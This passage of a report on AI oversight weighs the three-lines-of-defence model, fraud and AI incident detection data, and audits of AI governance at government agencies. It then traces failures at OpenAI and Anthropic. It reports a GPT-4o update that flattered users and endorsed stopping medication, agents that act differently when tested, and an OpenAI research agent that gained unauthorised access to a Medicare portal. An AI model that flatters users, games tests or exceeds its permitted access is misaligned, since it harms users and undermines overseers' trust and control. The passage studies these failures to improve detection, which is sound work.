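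More lines of defence can also blur responsibility further, because each may assume another has checked, as UBS's traders relied on risk control. An outside reviewer is more likely to help the insurer if she has a defined job that nobody inside can do independently and can go directly to the board.

### The UK Parliamentary Commission's verdict

The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after a series of banking scandals. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission's report, concludes that the three lines of defence appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. In much of the system, people had come to follow the process without using judgement.

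To strengthen the lines, the Commission recommended keeping them separate and making particular non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't run the bank, personally responsible for protecting the independence of the control functions. A bank would need the non-executives' agreement to dismiss its chief risk officer, head of compliance or head of internal audit.

The Commission also wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision with a committee. Senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or claiming that everyone had taken part in the decision. The proposal is close to the rule of one Accountable person in a responsibility matrix, except that a regulator could fine that person or ban them from the industry. Even so, the Commission thought reorganisation alone was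 very unlikely to prevent future failures.

Its judgement carries weight because it drew on extensive testimony about real failures. But it didn't compare banks that used the three lines with banks that didn't, so it can't show that the model made things worse. The financial industry gave a milder assessment in 2023. Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model* summarises a review that describes the model as a force for good, but also as contributing to disputes over accountability, duplicated work and knowledge that stays within one team.

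Defenders of the three lines model can answer that the banks implemented it badly. Turner describes how regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020 and ordered it to overhaul its risk management. Among other faults, they found that the bank lacked clearly defined roles, and Turner asks how the model could be expected to work there. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' consent. The bank dismissed over 5,300 people for this, but it had also dismissed some who reported the misconduct. Turner doubts that any version of the three lines could correct a culture that an organisation's leaders tolerate.

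That may be true of both banks, but if every failure counts as bad implementation, no failure can be evidence against the model. Bad implementation also seems common. Turner cites a 2019 survey of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives, in which 61% were only somewhat confident that their organisation could match each risk and control to a specific person or role, and 15% were not confident at all. A model that most organisations struggle to implement may be a poor choice even if it works well in the few that succeed.

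### Studies of whether the model works

A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without the three lines of defence and measure which kept their risks lower. Schuett looked for such evidence in 2022 and found no high-quality study of the whole framework's effect on risk. Later research may have filled this gap.

He did find studies of individual parts. Carcello and colleagues surveyed chief audit executives at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared internally audited business units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within one company is a good way to exclude differences between companies. However, the sample is small, and a recent audit may give managers a false sense of safety, which was part of the problem at UBS.

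A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi found that those following first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. The practices may have helped, but profitable companies can also afford more risk staff. Financial performance is also a poor measure of safety, since a company can profit for years from a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. Other studies in Schuett's review link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud detection.

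Schuett suggests that research is lacking because it is hard to assign companies at random to different structures, companies implement the model too differently to compare easily, and researchers may prefer to study profits because practitioners care about them. He regards past scandals as weak evidence against the model. He also gives little weight to its popularity as evidence in its favour, because companies may keep using it out of habit. He adds that the better question for an AI company is how to implement the model well, and the studies offer little help with that.

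### How organisations discover fraud

There is much more data on how organisations find out that an employee is cheating them. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The ACFE, a professional body, collected them from members who had investigated the frauds between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

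| How the organisation first detected the fraud | Share of cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% or less | 8 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 5% or less | 7 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 5% or less | 6 |
| External audit | 5% or less | 18 |
| Notification by the police | 5% or less | 24 |

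Tips detected more frauds than internal audit and management review combined. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These figures are the best evidence for the reporting channels the insurer set up for staff and customers. External auditors, who would form part of Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line, rarely found a fraud first.

ACFE also compared organisations that had a particular control with those that didn't:

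| Control | Median months with the control | Median months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 | 16 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 | 16 |
| Management review | 10 | 18 |
| Internal audit department | 12 | 18 |
| External audit of financial statements | 12 | 15 |

Frauds were shorter where someone was actively looking for them, and surprise audits were associated with a larger difference in duration than having an audit department. In banking and financial services, where the three lines model is most common, the median fraud lasted 8 months. This is encouraging, but the model may not be the reason, because banks also record and reconcile transactions more thoroughly than most companies.

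### What the fraud figures can't show

ACFE's data includes only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, so the 15% for internal audit is a share of detected frauds, not of all frauds. Suppose a group of companies detects 100 frauds, 15 of them through internal audit, and another 300 go undetected. The auditors would have caught less than 4% of all the frauds, but the published figure would still be 15%. The median of 12 months also leaves out frauds that are still running.

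The data also has no comparison group of organisations without fraud, so it can't show how often internal audit deters fraud. Of the victims, 80% had an internal audit department, but a company whose auditors deterred every would-be thief would not appear in the survey.

Comparing victims with and without a control is more informative, though it partly compares large organisations with small ones. Among victim organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% monitored their data proactively and 92% had an internal audit department, compared with 17% and 38% of smaller ones. Large organisations tend to have many controls, so the survey can't isolate the effect of one.

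A calculation from ACFE's own numbers shows how misleading a missing comparison can be. ACFE reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training and 29% hadn't. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so a large majority of tips would come from trained staff even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, the odds of a tip were only about 1.2 times as high with training:

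(71 / 29) / (67 / 33) ≈ 1.2

This is a rough estimate, since organisations differ in size, but it is far from a doubling.

Detection times also don't prove that one method is faster than another. If police discover a fraud after two years, the company's own controls have usually had two years to find it and failed, so the cases left for the police are likely to be the difficult ones. Automated monitoring may look fast partly because it catches frauds that leave an obvious trace in the accounts.

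Applying these findings to AI also requires caution, because people hide fraud on purpose. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and the most common way to conceal fraud was to forge documents. A model that misjudges claims doesn't usually forge the evidence, although some AI agents behave differently when they detect a test. Checking a random sample should therefore catch ordinary model errors more reliably than it would catch a trader like Kerviel, who could prepare for the checks he expected.

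Tips may work less well for AI failures than for fraud. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, which gives colleagues a reason to be suspicious. A claims handler who sees a fraud score of 0.8 has no such clue that the right score was 0.3, and the customer never sees the score. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, which is a reason to make reporting easy, but it is not evidence of how many AI failures staff and customers will report.

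## What AI incident records and public audits show about detection

Researchers have started to count how people discover AI failures, as the fraud examiners did for fraud, but their results seem to conflict. Organisations found 5% of publicly reported incidents through their own monitoring. At Microsoft, monitoring software found 62% of incidents in generative AI services. In a smaller collection drawn largely from court, regulatory and press records, 53% of incidents set off no alert. Public auditors have also examined two government bodies that had AI policies and committees, and asked who was monitoring the systems.

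### The 480 public incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. From 1,365 records, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 and dropped scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then used software to search these records for keywords and other details suggesting that the organisation involved had met requirements from the EU's AI Act, EU data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk.

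| Finding | Share of the 480 incidents |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own monitoring detected the failure | 5.0% (24 incidents) |
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes | 77.1% |
| No evidence of an accountability structure | 91.5% |
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |

"No evidence" means that the software found none in the public record. It looked for accountability structures by searching for words about responsibility and investigations. A company with a complete responsibility matrix would count as having none if no journalist mentioned it, and journalists covering a chatbot's false answer have little reason to do so. The 77.1% also isn't a rate of law-breaking, since the sample starts in 2020 and the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024.

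The 57.5% is more relevant to assigning authority. In over half the cases, somebody was able to take the system out of use, but typically did so only after harm and under outside pressure. Those organisations had the power to stop the system but were late either to learn that something was wrong or to become willing to act on it, and the records don't show which.

The 5% figure has a more basic problem, because only failures that become public can enter the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass through to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

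The chances of passing each filter multiply. A failure with an 80% chance of passing each one has a 26% chance of reaching the database, while a failure with a 50% chance at each has less than a 2% chance. Dramatic harm to a vocal, English-speaking consumer is most likely to pass them all. The case of the insurer's customer who waits four months for his money because of a wrong fraud score would probably not pass the second filter, since he doesn't know that software chose his queue.

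Failures that an organisation catches early are rarely reported publicly. Suppose companies have 1,000 failures and find 900 of them through their own monitoring, but only 5 of those 900 become public. Outsiders find the other 100, and 95 of those become public. The database would then contain 100 incidents, of which internal monitoring had found 5%, although it had found 90% of all failures. These numbers are invented, but they show that the published 5% is compatible with both very good and very bad monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many incidents that companies resolved internally.

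They also report that organisations which found a failure themselves complied far more often with the AI Act's monitoring requirement. Of the 24 internally detected incidents, 21 (87.5%) showed full or partial compliance, against 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). A gap this large was very unlikely to arise by chance, according to a statistical test.

A bigger worry than chance is that part of the gap is built into the measure. The software classified organisations as complying with the monitoring requirement based on monitoring keywords and how the incident came to light, so an organisation whose monitoring caught the failure was likely to count as compliant. The gap is much smaller under NIST's framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%. That comparison depends less on monitoring because it also covers responses such as withdrawing the system.

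Mumtaz and colleagues also suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if all organisations resembled those 24. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. Even as a rough projection, it is mostly circular, because organisations with monitoring would be counted as having it.

### Incident tickets at Microsoft

A company's internal records avoid many of these filters. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft incident tickets related to generative AI, and an equal number from the company's other cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024.

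| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to bring an incident under control | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit, but the ratio means generative AI incidents took about 72% longer. The 38.3% found by people includes incidents found by engineers as well as customers, so it isn't the share that outsiders found.

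The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents and raised more false alarms. Making them more sensitive would catch more incidents but raise even more false alarms. Chen and colleagues point instead to a lack of variety in the monitors. Microsoft had adapted many of them from other kinds of service, where a failure usually means an error or a delay. One monitor in the study raised an alert if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. It would not detect a fluent but wrong answer, because that counts as a successful call. Among the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, and users often had to report these.

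Staff brought incidents under control faster when a monitor had raised them, partly because the alert often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Only 9.3% of the incidents raised by monitors had to move to another team, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people. But monitors probably catch simpler faults, which would be quicker to repair however they were found. Generative AI incidents took longer to repair than others even when detected in the same way, so late detection can't fully explain the difference.

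These figures are dated. They end in February 2024, less than a year after the release of GPT-4, when 45.9% of Microsoft's generative AI services were still in development or preview. Services in preview naturally have fewer monitors than mature ones. The study also covers only one company. A ticket exists only if a monitor or a person detected a problem, so neither column of the table includes wrong answers that went undetected.

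Newer evidence is thinner. For the study described earlier of 156 severe Microsoft incidents from spring 2025, Ranganathan and colleagues used operational data without any prompts or answers to protect customers' privacy. Their data are therefore a poor guide to how often a working service gives wrong answers.

A more recent paper, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), describes a live system built on a language model agent. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which passed during most of the silent failures in the study. The best single detector was a person looking at the product as a user would. The team made this a weekly half-hour session in which nobody may write code. The observer checks how many alerts are noise, how late messages arrive, how much useful information they contain, and how good the answers are. Looking at the product this way consistently found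 more silent failures than the automated checks did.

The result is partly circular, as *When Errors Become Narratives* acknowledges, because the researchers had collected failures that the tests missed. Data from one system also can't establish a general rate. Still, the insurer could ask someone outside the data team to spend only half an hour a week submitting a few claims and reading the responses.

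The same team had a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, one of which made it wrongly report that a text had been cut short. An AI reviewer is therefore another changing component that someone has to own, test and monitor.

### Silent failures

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) labelled 36 real incidents and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The incidents came from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. Bajaj added 14 composite incidents based on anonymised company experience, but left them out of the 53%.

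| Kind of failure | Real incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an outage | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as giving the model outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, including a vendor's unannounced update | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, where the tests or measurements were at fault | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

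The pattern is plausible and agrees with the Microsoft study. Ordinary monitoring detects when a system stops answering but often misses bad answers. The 53% figure is much less certain. Evaluation failures are silent by definition in this scheme, because the part that failed is the one that should have raised the alarm. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. The 36 incidents are also not a random sample, and even if they were, the true overall share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

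Bajaj decided alone which incidents were silent. A second expert independently labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with her every time, but labelled only the kind of failure, not whether it was silent. Bajaj's judgement matters here because public documents often don't record whether an alert fired inside a company. For example, a tribunal can order an airline to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's false advice without establishing whether the airline had an alert. The definition of silent also seems to have shifted. Bajaj writes that silent failures come to light weeks to months later, yet more than half of the safety and compliance incidents were silent and the median time to detection for that group was three days. Her sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was not AI.

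Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of silent failure is more useful than the percentage. Some failures don't appear in any signal the organisation could collect from the system, so detecting them requires other evidence, such as a person's judgement of the answers. Others go unnoticed only because nobody set up the right monitor. For example, an update could harm the insurer's second-language customers without anyone noticing if nobody compares results by language. Bajaj believes that the right monitoring would have revealed most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures she studied. If she is right, organisations could catch many of the failures they now miss by choosing better things to measure.

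One category in Bajaj's scheme covers failures in the organisation around the system, such as an alert that goes to the wrong team, a missing procedure, or a risk that nobody was monitoring. All six examples in this category are composites rather than real incidents, because Bajaj found no public incident of purely this kind with enough documentation. The three lines model and the responsibility matrix are meant to prevent these failures, so public incident records are weakest on the cases that matter most for judging those tools. The absence of cases doesn't mean that such failures are rare.

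### Why the three figures differ

The studies sampled different populations and counted different things, so one event could appear in all three or in none:

| Event | Mumtaz and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Bajaj |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor alerts an engineer, who repairs the fault quietly | Usually absent | Monitor-reported | Usually absent |
| An engineer notices odd answers without any alert and repairs the fault | Usually absent | Reported by a person | Usually absent |
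| A customer complains and the company corrects the answer | Usually absent | Reported by a person | Usually absent |
| A customer wins a court case over a false answer, and no alert ever fired | Externally detected | Reported by a person, if anyone opened a ticket | Silent |

Most of the incidents in Microsoft's records would belong to the first three rows, which is why monitors do much better there than in the public database. The public studies mainly cover failures that got past a company's controls and then hurt someone. They are a poor measure of how well monitoring works because they leave out most of the failures it caught.

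Public collections also differ in what they count as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses and allegations, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public and ranks contributors by how many they make, so an increase in its records may partly reflect more effort from volunteers.

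To estimate the chance that its monitoring will catch its next failure, the insurer needs the planted faults and random checks described earlier, because none of the three figures measures this for any organisation. It should also record when each failure began, who noticed it first, whether an alert fired, and whether anyone outside the company knew. It could then calculate its own version of each figure and see whether its customers are finding problems before its staff do.

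### Governance on paper at the Australian tax office

Public auditors can check whether an organisation's committees and named roles do any work, which incident databases don't record. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) covers an agency that had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, mostly to judge which tax returns might be wrong. The auditors called its arrangements "partly effective". They looked closely at the 14 models the tax office had built and released over the previous ten months.

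| On paper | In practice |
|---|---|
| An ethics panel, set up in November 2021 for difficult cases | It had not met by April 2024 |
| Ethics assessments under the agency's own framework | 74% of the models in use had no completed assessment |
| A committee whose purpose included fulfilling the AI strategy | The tax office said it had no formal role in the strategy |
| Templates for routine, low-risk changes, to be reviewed every year | Nobody had reviewed the templates used to release the 14 models |
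| A rule that developers may not release their own code | Staff had broken it for two of the 14 models |

Business managers had approved all 14 models before release, and the data science lead had signed test memos for 12. The auditors found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the models' performance after release. The tax office had developed technical performance measures for only one model, and it had no general process for checking drift or deciding when a model needed retraining. Oversight was therefore weakest after release, which is the danger of fixing authority in advance.

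The release templates resemble the pre-approved change range described earlier. They let staff deploy a model as a routine change, without a new decision by the board that oversees IT changes. But the Australian National Audit Office found no evidence that the board had approved the templates used for these models. If a range has no documented approval or working review date, changes can go through without anyone having judged whether they belong in it.

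Roles were unclear, which a responsibility matrix might have exposed. The project documents named roles for developing the models but didn't clearly define their responsibilities. Some staff changed code and then reviewed their own changes. The agency also lacked a full list of its AI systems, and it couldn't assign owners to systems missing from the list. In September 2024 it told the auditors that they had seen every use of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee about another, which had processed 36 million documents.

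Internal audit had apparently noticed some of this early. In March 2022 it told the tax office's audit and risk committee that it had advised the data team on AI governance and had found gaps. The tax office couldn't find that advice when the external auditors asked for it. Internal audit carried out no audit of AI adoption across the tax office from July 2022 to March 2024. Three years after internal audit told the committee about the gaps, the external auditors reported many in the same area.

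An organisation can have data without learning whether it misses failures. More than 2,000 staff used approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 the agency knew of six breaches of its policy on them. The employees responsible had reported all six themselves, so the cases are no evidence that any control would detect a breach that the employee did not report.

The tax office also reported success rates of 97.86% and 99.60% for two models that pick out doubtful claims for work expenses. These are the shares of closed cases in which staff changed at least one claim, and they suggest that the models seldom waste auditors' time. The rates don't measure how many false claims the models missed, and the regular reports included no comparison with results from before the models existed.

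The auditors examined documents and procedures, and were still building the skills to test how AI tools behave. They didn't show that any of the 14 models was making wrong decisions. Where they found no evidence of monitoring, the tax office may have monitored models without recording it, though an organisation without such records would struggle to hand the work to a new employee. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a register of models and a common monitoring system fully working by December 2026.

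### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information. In a January 2026 memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the department's Office of Inspector General warned of a risk to patients. It found that two officials drove AI work at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides the department's health care, through an "informal collaboration", and that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials had introduced the tools for clinical use without involving the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

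That centre is the obvious second line of oversight for a clinical tool. Its lead on AI told inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness", but could report only one meeting with the office responsible for digital health, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026).

The department did have strict rules for AI that could affect health. It applied them to a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes, so that tool was tested before use and monitored afterwards. It did not apply them to the chat tools, because officials saw these as similar to search engines. But employees had since given the chat tools a riskier purpose, using them for much the same work as the note-taking tool. Of 135 instructions that employees had shared with each other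 for use in the chat tools, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

The clearest evidence about detection is that inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched a shared system to which staff send about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The tools had very likely made some mistakes. The inspectors cite research by Asgari and colleagues on AI-written clinical notes, which found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of it serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

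More likely, the reporting system gave staff no place to record AI as a cause. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the Defense Department's health agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but nobody made a formal decision. The department also couldn't tell afterwards whether staff had used AI to write a given medical record. A nurse's report of a wrong dose would go under medication errors even if a chat tool had introduced the mistake. The reporting system worked and employees used it heavily, but nobody could have found a pattern of AI errors in it. The insurer should therefore mark every letter and decision that its assistant influenced, so that staff can connect a later complaint to the assistant and the version in use at the time.

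Officials told the inspectors that they wanted to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", in line with government policy against unnecessary bureaucracy. This left much of the responsibility with individual doctors and nurses. They can check a note against what they know of the patient, but none sees enough notes to notice that a tool keeps omitting the same kind of information, so someone who can see notes from many hospitals has to look for such patterns.

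Neither tool could search the web at the time of the inspectors' review. One changed while they were writing, and the department later reported that it could now search the web. Advice to staff based on the earlier version may therefore already be out of date.

The VA Office of Inspector General relied on interviews and documents, and didn't count errors or identify any patient the tools had harmed. The department agreed with two of the inspector general's three recommendations and accepted the third in principle. It plans to finish the work by April 2027, about fifteen months after the first warning. It has already given the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

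In both countries, outsiders described weaknesses that people inside had already noticed. The Australian tax office's internal auditors had found gaps, and the American safety centre had asked for an AI category. This gives some support to the idea of a fourth line, since outside auditors may get a stalled warning acted on even when they aren't the first to see the problem. The evidence is stronger for the American case, where the inspectors attribute the first changes to their memorandum. The Australian external auditors say it isn't clear whether their work led to the tax office's improvements. Two audits are far too few to show how common such weaknesses are, especially since the Australian auditors chose an agency that uses technology heavily.

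### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies or audits compares organisations that use the three lines model or a responsibility matrix with organisations that don't, so they can't show whether either tool helps people detect AI failures. Mumtaz and colleagues come closest, but they compare incidents by who found them, and they acknowledge that a matched design would be better.

A matched study would pair organisations of similar size in the same industry, whose AI systems are similar and change equally often. The researchers would also have to establish how each organisation works in practice. The Australian tax office, for example, had an ethics panel on paper, so a researcher who relied on its committee list would have put it in the wrong group. It would be better to ask several employees separately who can stop the system, and to check when each committee last met.

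The hardest part is finding failures that researchers can identify whether or not a company notices them. Planted faults would work, because the researchers know when each one began. A vendor's update could also work. If a hundred companies rent the same model and the vendor replaces it on a known date, researchers can measure how long each company takes to notice the change, reach the person with authority, and decide what to do. The people timing these steps shouldn't know which companies use the three lines, and they shouldn't treat quick detection as proof of good oversight, because that would repeat the circularity in the study of 480 incidents.

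The study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose organisations without clear roles catch 40% of planted faults within a week, and those with clear roles catch 60%. With the same formula and the same standards of proof as in the earlier calculation about faulty letters, the number of faults needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

This assumes that every fault is an independent test, but an organisation that misses one planted fault will tend to miss the next. With ten faults in each organisation and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between their results, the number of faults needed must be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Each group would then need about 350 faults, which means 35 organisations, or 70 across both groups. A smaller difference between the groups would require many more.

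Few researchers could recruit 70 companies willing to let outsiders plant faults in their systems, but a large company with dozens of AI teams could run a smaller version itself. It could introduce a responsibility matrix in a randomly chosen half of the teams, plant the same faults in all of them for six months, and then extend the matrix to the rest. Random selection would prevent the best-run teams from being the first to adopt the matrix by choice. However, the result would apply to only one company, and teams might copy each other's habits. A matrix is easier to test this way than the three lines, because all the teams share the same risk department and internal auditors.

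## Three failures followed through the organisation

Without such a study, the next best evidence comes from single failures that can be traced from the original change to the repair. Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have described several in unusual detail. For each failure, it helps to ask what changed, who noticed first and which line they belonged to, whether they could stop it, how long the reversal took, and what the company did differently afterwards. The accounts don't sort staff into the three lines, so assigning people to a line takes some inference.

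### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication.

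OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also included other changes, some of them to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

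OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, and its scores on standard sets of questions generally looked good. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and OpenAI had just used the new signal to train the model to earn those ratings. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide on a release, although it had researchers working on related problems.

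In-house experts who talk to each new model before release were the first to notice anything. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers, so they belong in the first line, and they had no power to block the update. The company considered holding it back because of their impressions, but released it because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

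Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results outweigh the human testers' doubts. That seems right, but hindsight makes those doubts look more persuasive. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose they doubt 10 updates out of 50, and 2 of those 10 are harmful. If their doubts could block a release, the company would delay eight good updates to catch two bad ones. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that is probably still worth it, since most of the eight would be delayed by only a few days.

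After the release, OpenAI acted quickly. The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday staff monitoring early use and user feedback could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and whoever took charge on Sunday evidently had the authority to act.

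OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase that users could opt into, and announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference, so companies whose employees relied on ChatGPT had no warning.

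OpenAI's promise amounts to adding a row for "approve the model's behaviour" to a responsibility matrix, but OpenAI named nobody as Accountable in its post. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the April release, what the approval process was, and what score the model had to reach. By the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its repairs and hadn't arranged for outsiders to check them.

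### Anthropic's three faults

Almost every ChatGPT user could have run into the flattery. The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models that summer were much harder to see, because at first they affected fewer than one request in a hundred. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, traces them to three separate bugs:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
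|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Started on 4 September, still under way on one cloud platform when Anthropic wrote |
| Wrongly configured servers | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai words in an English answer, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug in the software that picks each next word | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly from other models | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

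The models hadn't changed, so a customer who compared version numbers would have seen no difference. The engineers who made the changes didn't see them as important either. The first fault got much worse on 29 August after a routine adjustment to how Anthropic spreads requests among its servers. The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Anyone sorting changes into "material" and "maintenance" would probably have classed both changes as maintenance.

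Users noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Users stand outside all three lines and could only complain or switch to another product.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can end well even if one step went wrong. The test results also varied too much from run to run to reveal it. If a fault affected 0.8% of answers, about eight on a 1,000-question test, the score would fall by less than one percentage point even if all eight became wrong. Tests that don't run on the servers customers use can also miss a routing fault entirely. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live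 systems.

The complaints were hard to use as well. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, particularly those nobody has submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the bugs. The company also had no clear way to match complaints with its recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change.

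Once engineers had found a cause, they could remove it without much delay. With the third bug, they also reversed the change on Sonnet 4, although they had never reproduced the fault there. This is sensible when the old version is known to work, because waiting to confirm the cause would have meant more days of bad answers for users.

Users learned different things from the two figures Anthropic gave for the routing fault. In a notice that Willison (2025) copied on 9 September, the company said the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and was resolved. In the postmortem eight days later, it added that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and that the repair had taken until 16 September to reach all of its own platforms. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share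 of people. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of meeting the fault. In practice the harm was concentrated among fewer people, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

The insurer might not have done better with its own checks. On an ordinary day in early August, the routing fault would have affected two or three of its 300 test claims, too few to stand out. In the worst hour on 31 August, it would have affected nearly 50. Running a few test claims every hour would therefore be more useful against this kind of fault than running all 300 once after each announced update.

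Anthropic's remedies were mostly technical: more sensitive tests, a check for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It announced no change in who may approve or stop anything. It asked users to keep reporting problems, since their examples had helped isolate the bugs.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI staff had asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The model was for internal use only. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that it lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

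The dates are unusually precise because an Australian senator asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
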